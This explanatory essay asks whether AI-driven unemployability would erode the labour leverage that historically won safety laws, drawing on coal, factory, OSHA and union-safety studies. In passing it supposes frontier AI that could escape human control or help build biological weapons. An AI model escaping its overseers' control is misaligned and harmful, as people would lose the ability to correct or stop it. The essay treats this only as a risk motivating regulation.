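# Would mass loss of labor's bargaining power weaken society's ability to demand AI safety?

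## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Workers have helped force safety rules on dangerous industries. They could do this because companies and governments needed their labor, their votes and the taxes on their wages. This dependence gives people leverage, which is the ability to make a company or government do something by harming its interests or withholding something it needs. Workers' leverage over their employers is called bargaining power. It depends on how much the workers' absence would hurt the employer and how well they can live without the job.

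Artificial intelligence (AI) might end that dependence. If machines did most work more cheaply than people, employers would have little use for most people. The companies building these machines are also working toward systems that many researchers expect to be dangerous, for example because they could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control. The worry is that people could lose their means of demanding AI safety shortly before the most dangerous systems arrive.

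This is a claim about more and less. Companies and governments have reasons of their own to avoid disasters, and nobody has to think that all safety rules would disappear. The claim is that the rules would come out weaker, or later, than if employers still needed most people. For that to be right, five things have to be true:

1. Workers' leverage did much to produce the safety rules of the past.
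2. Unemployability would destroy that leverage. People are unemployable in this sense when no employer would pay them a living wage, because machines do their work more cheaply.
3. Nothing else would replace the lost leverage.
4. The loss would come before the most dangerous AI.
5. People would have used the leverage to get frontier safety rules: binding rules meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier AI, the most capable systems in existence at a given time.

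The worry could hold without the historical premise, since workers who had never won a safety rule might still win one on AI. But most of the evidence that pressure from workers leads to safety rules is historical. If that evidence turned out to be weak, there would be little reason to expect much from workers on AI. The premises about losing and replacing leverage can also be partly true. An economy in which a fifth of adults had become unemployable would be very different from one in which nearly all had, and leverage might not fall in proportion.

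### Why safety rules might depend on who has power

In *Understanding Class*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2015) offers a simple model of how well an economy does at different levels of market regulation. With almost no regulation, people can't trust each other enough to do business well, while far too much keeps firms from adapting. The best level for society, counting things like pollution and job security as well as output, is somewhere in between. Firms care about profit, which Wright argues peaks at a lower level of regulation, partly because other people bear some of the harm. The actual level of regulation depends, at least in part, on the relative power of the two sides.

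In this model, firms want some regulation because they'd do better at the social optimum than with no rules. So if workers lost all their leverage, there would presumably still be rules, but ones that suited AI companies. Wright adds that regulation tends to strengthen workers, so firms may resist even rules that would raise their profits. This feedback could plausibly also run in reverse, with people who lose leverage losing existing rules, which would reduce their leverage further.

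Wright drew these curves to make an argument rather than estimating them from data, and he says he doesn't know which version of the feedback is realistic. He also lets "workers" stand for everyone who would gain from the socially best level of regulation. That's a convenient shortcut for wages or factory hazards, but for frontier AI it amounts to assuming that workers would use their power to protect the whole public, which is the fifth premise.

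### Four channels

Leverage reaches companies and governments in four main ways.

- Strikes. When workers stop working, the employer loses output and keeps losing it until it gives way or finds replacements. A machine that does the same job is a permanent replacement.
- Union organization. A union turns scattered complaints into a standing body with staff and money, which can bargain and lobby between strikes. Much of that money comes from members' dues, so a union whose members lose their wages is in trouble even if they all stay loyal.
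- Votes. Politicians who want to win elections have to care what large groups of voters want. Losing a job doesn't take away the franchise, the right to vote, though people without work may use it less or find that fewer politicians listen.
- Taxes. Governments live largely on taxing wages and the things wage earners buy, which gives them a reason to keep workers productive and reasonably content. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that states living on taxes from AI capital would lose that reason, much like rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue.

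The comparison to rentier states fits less closely than that paper suggests. Its claim that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in government, and that lack of say is closer to the actual worry.

The claim that unemployability would destroy workers' leverage is therefore four claims, and they aren't equally plausible. Workers replaced by machines would almost certainly lose the leverage they get from striking, but whether workers would lose the leverage they get from voting is very much an open question.

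### What kind of power would people lose?

Labor scholars also sort workers' power by its source. *The Power Resources Approach* (Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster, 2018) sets out the standard scheme, which goes back to Wright and the sociologist Beverly Silver. Structural power comes from a worker's place in production and in the labor market, and even unorganized workers have it. Part of it comes from the damage a stoppage does. On an assembly line, for example, a few people could easily halt a whole factory. The rest comes from being hard to replace, through rare skills or low unemployment, and from having something else to live on.

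Associational power comes from being organized in a union, party or movement. It can make up for some missing structural power, but Schmalz and colleagues don't think it can replace structural power completely.

Unemployability removes the structural power of the people it affects, because an employer loses nothing when someone it would never hire refuses to work. Associational power could last longer, since people without jobs can still join a party or protest. The premise that nothing would replace the lost leverage depends on whether associational power can achieve much without structural power. Schmalz and colleagues give examples of people outside ordinary employment exerting pressure. Street blockades can work for people who earn no wage, and self-employed minibus and motorcycle taxi drivers in Uganda organized despite having little influence on government. But other people still depended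 on those drivers' work, so they are only a partial guide to a population whose work nobody needs.

Two later additions to the scheme, institutional power and societal power, make total loss look less likely. Institutional power consists of legal rights and procedures that workers can keep using after the strength that won them has faded. Societal power comes from allies and from winning public arguments. Neither requires the person using it to have a job, but it is unclear how long legal rights would last with nobody strong enough to defend them.

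Structural power is also spread very unevenly. *Unions for AI safety*, a forum essay, argues that AI engineers are so hard to replace that a union of them across several companies could demand a pause or slower development. If that's right, most people could lose their structural power while a small group of workers kept a lot of it.

### Weak bargaining power is a different condition

Workers can lose a lot of bargaining power even when nearly all of them have jobs. Since the early 1980s, the labor share in the United States, the part of national income paid to workers, has fallen and the market value of companies has risen, while average unemployment and inflation have stayed low. Economists Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers think a decline in worker power explains this combination better than growing monopoly does (their paper is summarized in Brookings' *Declining worker power and American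 economic performance*). More monopoly would fit the changes in the labor share and profits, but it would not easily explain the falls in unemployment and inflation. Union membership also fell in this period, from 20.9% of the American workforce in 1980 to 11.9% in 2000, according to Schmalz and colleagues.

Automation may never make people unemployable. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which the outcome depends on the pace of automation and on whether there is a limit to how complex a task people can do. If automation is slow enough, there is always work for people and wages may rise forever. If there is such a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse.

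Nearly all the historical evidence comes from economies where employers still needed large numbers of people. It can show whether safety got worse as unions weakened, but applying it to a world where most people have nothing an employer wants is an extrapolation.

The two conditions also call for different remedies. A guaranteed income would strengthen the position of a nurse whom the hospital needs, because she could afford to refuse a bad contract, but it would give no bargaining power to someone whose refusal would affect nobody. To address this, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that states give each citizen a key to a portion of computing power that only that citizen can activate or lease out. People could then withhold computing power as workers can now withhold their labor.

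### Rules for workplaces and rules for frontier AI

Much of what people say about labor and AI concerns workplace AI rules, meaning rules on how employers use AI on their staff. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and to consult or even negotiate with staff before introducing it. It also proposes new bargaining rights for unions and seats for workers on company boards. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments, distinguishes responses such as training from attempts to regulate the technology itself, for example by putting conditions on its deployment or slowing its use to replace labor.

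Frontier safety rules would require measures such as testing, outside audits, government approval before release, or a pause in development. They address different harms from the workplace rules on IPPR's list, so a company could follow all of those workplace rules while training a model capable of designing a pathogen, and a model that passed every safety test could still put a whole office out of work.

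The people at risk differ too. A miner who strikes over gas in the tunnels is protecting himself and the people next to him. A catastrophe caused by frontier AI would mostly harm people who neither work for the developer nor buy from it, so no particular group of workers has a special reason to give up wages to prevent it. When the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, negotiates terms for AI in scriptwriting, that is decent evidence that unions can shape how employers use AI, but weak evidence that they would use their leverage to get models tested for catastrophic risks. Similarly, a union's failure to save jobs from automation doesn't show that the public can't win an audit requirement.

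Limits on replacing workers might have one effect in common with AI safety rules. If strong enough, they would cut the revenue that AI companies expect, and could slow frontier development even if no one adopted them to reduce catastrophic risk.

### Where the worry comes from

Most of the existing argument is about democracy or human influence in general. In 2021 the political scientist Carles Boix warned in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* that AI could widen inequality and make advanced democracies less stable, though he thought growth and capable governments might offset this. Later writers have been more pessimistic, arguing that elites accept democracy partly because they need workers and fear revolts, and that automation would weaken both motives. In a broader version of the argument, known as gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy,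 the state and culture as machines replace them, without any AI having to seize power. Drawing on that idea, the Substack writer jesswhittles suggested in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* that job loss and human extinction may be more closely related than they sound, because people could become too powerless to control the resources they live on.

In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that the field of AI safety pays too much attention to misuse and catastrophe and too little to livelihoods. The paper won an Outstanding Position Paper award at ICML, a machine learning conference. They say that AI diminishes workers' bargaining power, and that replacing human labor could weaken the control people have through voting and consumer choices. But their remedies are retraining, unemployment insurance, open training data, watermarks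 on AI-generated content and royalties for creators. They considered slowing AI progress but preferred to help society adapt, because they thought development would probably move elsewhere.

Their main claim is that mass job loss is itself a safety problem. Whether that is true doesn't depend on how much job loss affects anyone's ability to get safety rules for frontier AI.

A forum essay that called falling labor participation an alignment risk (alignment being the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) comes closer. Its author estimated a 30% to 50% chance that advanced AI would cause sustained real unemployment of around 20% or more within 20 years, and argued that this would bring political and economic turmoil and weaken public institutions just when they had to respond to a severe AI threat. The timing matches the worry, but the mechanism is weakened institutions rather than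 lost bargaining power. Either problem could occur without the other, since a government in disarray might fail to respond even to voters with great leverage, while an efficient, well-funded one might ignore people it no longer needed.

Hardly anyone has argued in detail that workers' loss of leverage would leave frontier AI without safety rules. Sterri and Skjelbred are among the few who connect job loss directly to rules on frontier AI, and they expect the opposite effect. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, they argue that rapid, widespread job loss could lead labor movements around the world to demand an enforceable international ban on frontier AI research. They think the job loss has to be rapid because, if it is gradual, some workers find new jobs, elites manage the rest with small concessions, and people blame themselves for failing to retrain.

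Their hope and the worry both assume that large job losses come before the most dangerous AI. They differ on what people can still do once the losses begin. Anger would presumably grow as jobs disappeared, while workers' leverage shrank, so much depends on whether there is a period when enough people are alarmed and employers still need enough of them. Sterri and Skjelbred allow that the expectation of automation alone might be enough to mobilize workers. That would help a good deal, because people who expect to lose their jobs but still have them can go on strike.

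## How did workers force safety rules on dangerous industries?

The clearest American case of a strike winning a safety law is the 1969 coal miners' strike in West Virginia. The miners struck over black lung, a disease caused by breathing coal dust, which scars the lungs and can eventually kill. Britain had accepted it as a work injury in 1943, but most American doctors still considered miners' breathing trouble a normal part of the job. According to e-WV's *Black Lung Movement*, an entry in the state's online encyclopedia, miners had repeatedly asked their union, the United Mine Workers of America, to fight for compensation since 1942. The union's leaders ignored or sidetracked them until 1968, and even then supported a campaign only at the state level.

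Disasters alone had brought miners little protection. After an explosion killed at least 361 of them at Monongah, West Virginia, in 1907, Congress created a Bureau of Mines, but it ended up concentrating on production. After 119 died at West Frankfort, Illinois, in 1951, Congress passed a law so full of loopholes that President Truman criticized it as he signed it. e-WV's *Coal Mine Health and Safety Legislation* blames lobbying by coal operators. Ken Hechler, who wrote the article, fought for the 1969 federal law as a West Virginia congressman, so he was not a neutral source.

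### Farmington and the black lung strike

Before dawn on November 20, 1968, an explosion at Consolidation Coal's No. 9 mine near Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. Television carried the news and the official reactions across the country. The governor said such things were a hazard of being a miner. Tony Boyle, president of the miners' union, came to the smoking mine and praised its owner as "one of the better companies" on safety.

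Three doctors, I. E. Buff, Donald Rasmussen and Hawey Wells, held meetings around the coalfields to teach miners about the disease. In December a small group of miners formed the Black Lung Association and hired a lawyer to draft a compensation bill for the state legislature. The union's district president in Charleston ordered local branches not to fund the association and warned that the union could expel members for joining.

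Nyden's *Rank-and-File Rebellions in the Coalfields, 1964-80* describes how the strike spread. On February 18, 1969, a miner at the East Gulf mine poured the water out of his lunch pail. By custom, union miners would not go underground after someone had done this, so the whole shift walked off in a wildcat strike, one the union hadn't authorized. By the end of the week 12,000 men were on strike, and by the following Tuesday 30,000 were.

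On February 26 Governor Arch Moore told marchers at the Capitol that if the bill failed in the current session, he would put it first on the agenda in July. They interrupted him, shouting that they wanted it now and wouldn't work without it (Peeks, 1969, *Coal Miners Sound Call Of "No Law, No Work"*, Charleston Gazette, February 27). The same day a committee of the state's lower house produced a very weak version of the bill. Two days later the full house passed a much stronger one, 94 to 1.

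The strike was illegal, but by March 5, when the state senate took up the bill, 40,000 of the state's 43,000 miners had joined it. The senators still chose a weaker version. On March 8, the last day of the session, both houses agreed on something close to the stronger bill, and the miners stayed on strike until Moore signed it on March 12. The law set dust standards and created a state fund to compensate miners with black lung.

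This is about as strong as historical evidence gets that a strike affected a law. Twice, legislators put forward a weak bill and gave way within days, while nearly the whole industry was shut down. Nyden plainly sympathizes with the strikers, but Peeks's report, written at the time, also describes about 30,000 strikers and the refusal to wait until July.

The union's leadership contributed almost nothing. *Black Lung Revolt in West Virginia*, an article published in the magazine Dissent that year, describes the strike as partly a protest against union officials who hadn't fought for safer mines. The miners' associational power came instead from the Black Lung Association and from habits built up over decades of union life, such as never crossing a picket line.

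Many of the people who stood to gain most couldn't strike, because the disease or an accident had already disabled them. They relied on miners who could still work. In June 1970 the Disabled Miners and Widows of Southern West Virginia called another wildcat strike, over the failure of the companies and the union to help disabled miners, and more than 40,000 miners joined it. This is a somewhat encouraging precedent for people who lose their jobs to machines, but the strike depended on a large number of people who still had jobs and would give up wages for those who didn't.

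### The federal Coal Act

The Johnson administration proposed a federal coal safety bill in 1968, but it died in Congress. In 1969, after Farmington and the strike, a new bill passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 389 to 4, according to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. President Nixon threatened to veto it over the cost of compensating miners with black lung. About 1,200 workers went on strike in response, and he signed the bill on December 30.

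Nyden thinks fear of a much bigger strike, spreading across several states, helped persuade Congress. Hechler credits the strike too, along with the television coverage, the doctors' testimony, the Farmington widows he brought to Washington at his own expense, and the aides in his and Ralph Nader's offices who helped draft the bill and lobby for it. All of these may have contributed, and it would be very hard to say how much each did. The vote was 389 to 4, so the bill would probably have passed without some of them. The pressure may have had more effect on how strict the law was than on whether it passed.

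It was very strict for its time. MSHA's *Federal Coal Mine and Safety Act of 1969*, from the federal agency that now inspects mines, and Hechler between them list these main provisions:

- Federal inspectors had to visit every underground coal mine four times a year and every surface mine twice, without warning.
- They could shut a mine when they found a life-threatening hazard.
- Every violation brought a fine, and willful violations could bring criminal penalties.
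- Mines had to limit the dust in the air, improve ventilation and roof supports, and use electrical equipment that didn't spark.
- Miners who reported unsafe conditions couldn't lose their jobs for it. They could also request an inspection themselves, as MSHA notes elsewhere.
- Miners disabled by black lung, and the widows of those it killed, got federal payments.

Enforcement was a struggle from the beginning, and Hechler says Nixon's appointees weakened it. On the first anniversary of the law's signing, an explosion at Hyden, Kentucky, killed 38 miners. According to Nyden, the owners had told the miners to set off between 100 and 200 sticks of dynamite with an illegal fuse, though the legal limit was ten. Congress made it easier to qualify for black lung payments in 1972, and the Reagan administration made it harder again in 1982.

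Still, mines became much safer. Accidents killed 260 American coal miners in 1970 and 16 in 2014, though part of that drop must be because there were fewer miners. Black lung also fell steeply but then came back. *A Scourge Returns* (Arnold, 2016) reports that among miners with at least 25 years underground, 0.33% had the most severe form in 2000 and 3.23% had it in 2012. A former foreman told Arnold that company officials had instructed him to alter dust readings. He also said he had felt able to stop unsafe work when the union was stronger.

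In *Digging Our Own Graves*, Smith (2020) concludes that preventing disease at work ultimately depends on workers' organized ability to defend themselves. She worked for the Black Lung Association in the 1970s and has studied the movement ever since. But researchers also blame the thinner coal seams that companies now mine, which put more silica, a particularly harmful mineral, into the dust. One foreman's memories aren't enough to separate these causes, and statistical comparisons of union and non-union mines are a better test.

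### The British factory laws

British mill workers won their first important protections with far less leverage than the West Virginia miners had. According to the Peel Web, a history site, mills came to depend on child labor because the automatic spinning machine of 1824 required up to nine child assistants for each adult spinner, rather than one or two. Workers formed local "short-time committees" to campaign for a ten-hour day. The committees chose witnesses for a parliamentary inquiry under Michael Sadler, and the movement held huge rallies in Yorkshire in 1832 and 1833.

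Spinners sometimes went on strike. Macmillan's *The Early Labor Movement in Britain* mentions a general strike of adult cotton spinners in Manchester in 1810. But the ten-hours campaign worked mainly through Parliament, and most mill workers had no vote, so they needed allies who could vote or who sat in Parliament. Richard Oastler, the campaign's best-known speaker, spent so much of his own money on it that he went to prison for debt. Lord Ashley, an aristocrat, and John Fielden, a mill owner, brought in the bills. People were shocked by children's everyday working conditions, and no single disaster set off the campaign.

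The Factory Act of 1833 limited children's hours and created inspectors, but it didn't give workers the ten-hour day they wanted. *Factory reform in the 1840s* (richardjohnbr, 2011) concludes that the government had outmaneuvered them. The movement spent the next few years divided and distracted. A ten-hours bill failed by ten votes in 1846, then passed the following year under a new government. Spartacus Educational's *1847 Factory Act* quotes a former factory inspector who described the bill's passage as "one continued triumph."

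The 1847 law covered women and teenagers. Mill owners soon got around it with relays, starting and stopping groups of workers at different times so that the machines could run from 5:30 a.m. to 8:30 p.m. Early in 1850 a court ruled in effect that this was legal. In *The Ten Hours' Bill*, written for the *Neue Rheinische Zeitung. Politisch-Ökonomische Revue*, Friedrich Engels called the law's main provisions "as good as abolished." Later that year Parliament required work to fall between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals. The Peel Web explains that this made relays much less useful but gave the owners an extra half hour of work.

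So people who couldn't vote, and who held no strike on the scale of West Virginia's, still got a law. It took well over a decade, they relied heavily on sympathetic members of the upper classes, and within three years the owners had won back part of what they had lost. The mills needed these workers' labor throughout.

### The Triangle fire

On March 25, 1911, fire broke out at the Triangle Waist Company, which made women's blouses on the top three floors of a ten-story building in New York. Workers on the ninth floor found exits illegally locked, and the fire department's ladders reached only the seventh. The fire killed 146 people, most of them young women. More than 100,000 people joined a mourning procession and another 400,000 watched, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission*.

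New York's blouse makers, including Triangle's, had shown they could stop production with a large strike in the winter of 1909–10. But the new factory laws didn't require a strike. Reformers, teachers, and civic and religious leaders formed a Committee on Safety, which lobbied the state legislature for an investigation. In June the legislature created an investigating commission led by Robert Wagner, the state senate's majority leader, and Al Smith, another legislator. Samuel Gompers, head of the American Federation of Labor, sat on the commission and helped win union support for it. Frances Perkins, later the U.S. labor secretary, took its members to see factories.

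Wagner and Smith came from Tammany Hall, the Democratic political machine in New York City, and many people expected them to bury the inquiry. But they may have had a reason not to, because Tammany could no longer win elections on the Irish vote alone, according to WorldHistory.us. Most of the dead were women, who couldn't vote in New York until 1917, so the politicians presumably wanted the votes of the victims' male relatives and neighbors.

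The commission heard 472 witnesses, and its staff investigated 3,385 workplaces. Thirteen of the 17 bills it submitted became law between 1912 and 1914, covering fire safety, ventilation, sanitation and machine guards. Mission US's *Results of the New York State Factory Investigating Commission, 1915* (2020) reproduces the commission's own list, which starts with factory registration and physical examinations for children. Employers also had to keep factory doors unlocked during working hours and make sure they opened outward, according to Cry Wolf Project's *Triangle Factory Laws*.

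The commission soon met resistance. It lost an ally in 1913, when the legislature removed Governor William Sulzer from office, and employers complained that the laws were impractical and would drive factories to other states. In 1914 the commission replied that it hadn't found a single manufacturer who intended to leave because of them, though it was defending its own work. The legislature then passed a number of bills to weaken the laws, and the governor at the time vetoed all but one.

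### The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970

Only patchy state laws protected most American workers until the Occupational Safety and Health Act let the federal government set and enforce safety standards in most workplaces. Historians disagree about how much pressure from workers helped get the Act passed.

Judson MacLaury, the Labor Department's historian, emphasizes the government's role. In 1967 it emerged that almost a hundred uranium miners had died of lung cancer, and the labor secretary imposed a radiation standard on his own authority. MacLaury's *The Job Safety Law of 1970* says this episode decisively shaped the broader safety bill that President Johnson sent to Congress in January 1968. His later paper, *Tragedy in the Uranium Mines* (1998), says the Act owed its existence to the Johnson administration's progressive outlook.

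Donnelly (1982), in *The Origins of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970*, credits ordinary workers with the law. The rate of deaths at work was falling in the 1960s, from 21 per 100,000 workers in 1960 to 19 in 1967. The New York Times ran only seven articles on the subject in 1967, the year officials drafted the first bill. Union leaders showed little interest either, and the 1964 platform of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, gave safety 11 sentences on page 22 of 24. But workers kept striking over safety. In 1965, more than 17,000 miners struck after a company fired five men for refusing unsafe work, and 12,000 Philadelphia truck drivers struck over a similar firing. Johnson was doing badly in the polls and needed these workers' votes. Nixon wanted them too, and answered the Democrats' bill with a weaker one.

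Donnelly is more convincing when he rules out causes of the law than when he proposes them. He notes that safety accounted for at most 1.6% of strikes in any year of the 1960s and takes this as a sign of union leaders' indifference, but it also counts against his own theory. His evidence that the walkouts influenced Johnson or Nixon is mostly their timing. The electoral part of his argument seems stronger, because both parties were visibly competing for working-class voters. Even the US Chamber of Commerce, which had fought Johnson's bill, came to support Nixon's version, partly because it thought some kind of law was inevitable.

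By then union leaders were lobbying hard. An attempt to substitute Nixon's bill in the Senate fell two votes short, and the final law was closer to what the unions wanted. But they lost a provision that would have let the labor secretary close a plant where workers were in imminent danger, a power inspectors already had in coal mines.

Inspectors began enforcing the Act in 1971, and employers soon went to court. In 1978 the Supreme Court let employers turn away inspectors who had no warrant, and in 1980 it made the government show scientifically that stricter exposure limits were needed. Meanwhile, the law had made unions more active on safety. The share of sampled major union contracts that provided for unions and managers to cooperate on safety rose from 5% in 1963–64 to 44% in 1974–75.

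### The Shell strike of 1973

The Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union thought the 1970 Act was far too weak and wanted every refinery to have a joint committee of workers and managers with real power to deal with hazards. Oil companies dismissed the idea in 1971, but many of them accepted it two years later. Priest (2018), in *Cat Crackers and Picket Lines*, explains that the companies' profits were falling and they didn't think the issue was worth risking a long strike.

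It wasn't enough for Shell, which said the union was really after control over staffing. In January 1973 more than 4,000 workers walked out of five refineries and three chemical plants. There had been no great disaster to win them sympathy, so the union looked for allies. Eleven environmental groups backed a national boycott. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2016) reports that Shell's American sales had fallen by 20% to 25% by April. It also mentions angry letters from Sierra Club members who didn't see what the workplace had to do with the environment.

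Yet *Our Lives Are at Stake* (Weisberg and Erlandson, 1973), an account from one of the striking branches, says that Shell's production didn't suffer and that the company lost no profits. Both could be right, since the account also says that other oil companies helped by buying Shell's gasoline. Automation had already made it possible for supervisors and engineers to run refineries during a strike, which took away most of the strikers' structural power.

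The union was running out of money, and many members in Texas didn't want to stay on strike for months over health committees. The union gave in around the start of June and accepted committees that could advise but left final decisions to managers. Lawyers, Guns & Money says the strike "was not exactly won," but adds that nearly all the union's later contracts had much stronger health and safety clauses. Those gains depended on the union rather than on a law, and by the early 1980s refinery closures and staff cuts had put it in desperate retreat.

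### What recurs

These histories repeatedly involve a visible disaster, an organized group that could stop production, and politicians who needed that group's votes. Only the coal miners clearly had all three. The New York reformers had a terrible fire and an electoral opening, and didn't need a strike. The British campaigners had neither a single great disaster nor many votes, which may be part of why they took so long. The Shell strikers were organized but couldn't stop production.

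Coal allows a rough comparison because its disasters were so frequent. Donnelly notes that two mine explosions in December 1907 killed 600 workers, and that 35 magazine articles but no major safety law followed within two years. In 1969, a much smaller disaster, together with a strike, led to the toughest mine safety law the country had yet passed. Miners' leverage may have made the difference, but by 1969 there was also television, and Washington was much more willing to regulate business.

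All of these cases are well known because workers gained something from them, and they were chosen for this section for the same reason. They can show how pressure from workers succeeded, but not how often it failed or how much safety would have improved without it. For example, MacLaury describes how U.S. Steel, alarmed by its own accident figures, set up a safety committee in 1908 with orders to cut accidents as much as possible, and how other industries then copied it.

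## How much of industrial safety depended on unions?

Comparing unionized workplaces with similar non-union ones can help show how much safety generally depended on pressure from workers. Safety laws that passed without much help from workers are also useful evidence, as are cases where workers opposed the rules.

### Union and non-union coal mines

Underground coal mining is a good place to look for an effect of unions on safety, because it is dangerous, the government keeps detailed records of it, and the United Mine Workers have campaigned for safety since 1890. But most studies of the 1970s and 1980s found no sign that union mines were safer, and several found that they reported more injuries. Appleton and Baker, for example, compared 213 mines in eastern Kentucky and western Virginia in 1978 and found more injuries in the union mines, including relatively serious ones.

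Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, returned to the question with better data. She combined the mine safety agency's quarterly records on 2,645 underground mines from 1993 to 2010 with Energy Department records of which mines had a union. She compared injury rates at union and non-union mines, adjusting for size, age, productivity, location, mining method, and each mine's past injuries and penalties.

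Union mines had about 24% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and amputations, and about 65% fewer deaths than nonunion mines. Both figures are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 14% to 32% for traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% for deaths. Deaths were rare, with 353 in 18 years, 75 of them at union mines. The benefit was clearest at large mines, perhaps because unions at small mines struggle to run a safety committee and send someone on every inspection.

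Union mines also reported about 15% more injuries overall, because they reported about 35% more of the less visible injuries, such as those caused by repeated movements. Morantz thinks much of this gap comes from differences in reporting. A non-union miner may keep quiet about a bad back for fear of losing his job, but an employer can't easily hide an amputation, let alone a death. Her results fit this explanation, since union mines compare better on injuries that are harder to conceal.

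Appleton and Baker's method probably wasn't the whole reason they found no safety benefit from unions, because Morantz still found one when she applied a similar method to her own data. As late as 1993–98, union mines had only about 8% fewer traumatic injuries than nonunion mines, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap then grew to more than 30%. One union official told Morantz it can take "a generation to institutionalize a robust safety culture," and her best guess about the delay is that the union needed decades to train enough people to use the rights miners had won under the Coal Act.

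These findings are still correlations. Morantz couldn't measure how experienced the miners were or how profitable each mine was, and either might affect both safety and unionization. On the other hand, if dangerous mines are more likely to unionize, as most researchers think, her figures understate the benefit. She also looked at mines that gained or lost a union during the period, but only 164 had usable data, and many had gone through some upheaval at about the same time, such as a change of owner. At those mines, having a union was associated with about 62% fewer deaths but only about 10% fewer traumatic injuries, which again could be chance.

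A comparison of union and non-union mines also misses any safety gains that unions brought to both. The Coal Act covers non-union mines too, so if miners' pressure did a lot to get it passed, the gap between the two leaves out much of what that pressure achieved. Some non-union owners may also have improved safety to keep the union out.

### Unions that barely won

A dangerous factory gives workers more reason to want a union and inspectors more reason to visit. So even a union that did nothing could seem to cause more inspections and more injuries.

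Sojourner and Yang, in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, estimate a union's effect by studying close elections. American workers usually get a union by majority vote. A factory where the union got 51% probably had much the same hazards, managers and grievances as one where it got 49%, so if their records then diverge, the union is the likely cause. This method, called regression discontinuity, is much more credible than a plain correlation because it doesn't depend on measuring every other difference between union and non-union workplaces.

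They matched 31,052 workplaces that had held union elections between 1985 and 2009 to the records of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the agency that enforces the 1970 Act. They estimate that a union win caused:

- about 7 more inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces, where the average in their sample was 30
- a rise of about 27 percentage points in the share of inspections that a union representative attended
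- about 2.2 more violations a year per 100 workplaces
- about $139 more in penalties a year per workplace, though the evidence for this is weaker

All the extra inspections came from complaints, while the number OSHA schedules itself didn't increase. We'd expect this if unions were helping workers complain, but not if the workplaces that voted for a union had just been more dangerous.

The data failed one check. If chance decides close elections, the number of elections should change smoothly as the union's vote share crosses 50%, but it jumps there, perhaps because companies and unions fight over individual ballots after a close vote. The study's results probably still hold, because workplaces where unions barely won looked much like those where they barely lost before the election, and the results were similar when Sojourner and Yang left out the closest votes.

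It is much less clear whether anyone was safer as a result. The estimated effect on injuries is an increase, but it isn't statistically significant, and OSHA's files are missing well over half of all deaths at work. An earlier version of the research, *Effects of Unionization on Workplace Safety* (Sojourner, 2014), concluded that the effect on deaths was either small or hidden by noisy data. *Labor Unions and Workplace Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2022) also studied close elections, with better accident records, and found no detectable effect on the average accident rate. It did find some improvement in safer workplaces, those with fewer than two accidents a year per 100 workers.

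More inspections should prevent some injuries. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on OSHA's priority list. An inspection led to a drop of about 20% the following year in injuries serious enough to keep people off work or restrict their duties, but had no detectable effect after that. Even if that figure held everywhere, 7 extra inspections per 1,000 workplaces would cut such injuries by only about 0.14%, far too little for any of these studies to detect. If unions make work much safer, it must be mainly in other ways, such as training people, fixing hazards before an inspector arrives, or making managers worry about complaints.

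The miners' union was well placed to do these things. Its contract with the main group of coal operators even let safety committees shut down hazardous parts of a mine in extreme cases. A new union that narrowly won its election is usually much weaker, and only about half of newly certified unions ever sign a first contract. So both sets of results could be right. Strong unions in very dangerous industries may save many lives, while a typical new union mostly helps enforce the law.

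### Drugs, cars and clean air

Some of the strictest American safety laws protect customers or the general public, and strikes had little to do with those.

Until 1962, a company could start selling a new drug in the United States unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within a set time, and it didn't have to prove that the drug worked. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating the industry, but by that summer other senators had greatly weakened his bill. Then newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies. They also reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking the company for more evidence. Within months Congress unanimously passed a much stronger bill, which required companies to prove that a new drug was effective and to wait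 for the FDA to approve it.

This law is the closest of those discussed here to a rule requiring government approval before a company releases an AI model. It resulted from a disaster that happened mostly abroad, a reviewer who refused to give in, and a senator who already had a bill in Congress.

Car safety followed a similar course. In the mid-1960s nearly 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, and carmakers tended to blame the drivers. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that the cars themselves were at fault. General Motors hired private detectives to look into his life, and in March 1966 its president had to apologize to him at a Senate hearing. By September President Johnson had signed a law that required the federal government to set safety standards for new cars.

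Unions were more involved in the environmental laws. In 1948, smog from U.S. Steel's plants killed 20 people in Donora, Pennsylvania. The steelworkers' union, whose members and their families were among the main victims, pushed for a federal investigation. The Daily Climate, an environmental news site, says the union's continued campaigning paved the way for the Clean Air Act and several other laws. That seems to give the union too much credit. The Clean Air Act didn't gain strong enforcement powers until 1970, after a huge oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, and the first Earth Day, which drew around 20 million people. President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely opponent in the next election, were also competing to look tough on pollution.

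Still, unions did help. The United Auto Workers (UAW), for example, paid for much of the organizing behind Earth Day. But such support was unusual. *Labor's Defense of Social Regulation* describes the labor movement as dominated by narrow economic goals throughout the 1960s, with only a few exceptions.

So the public can win strict rules without strikes, through a scandal, good reporting and politicians who want votes. People without jobs could do that too, which is a serious objection to the worry that mass unemployability would leave the public unable to demand AI safety.

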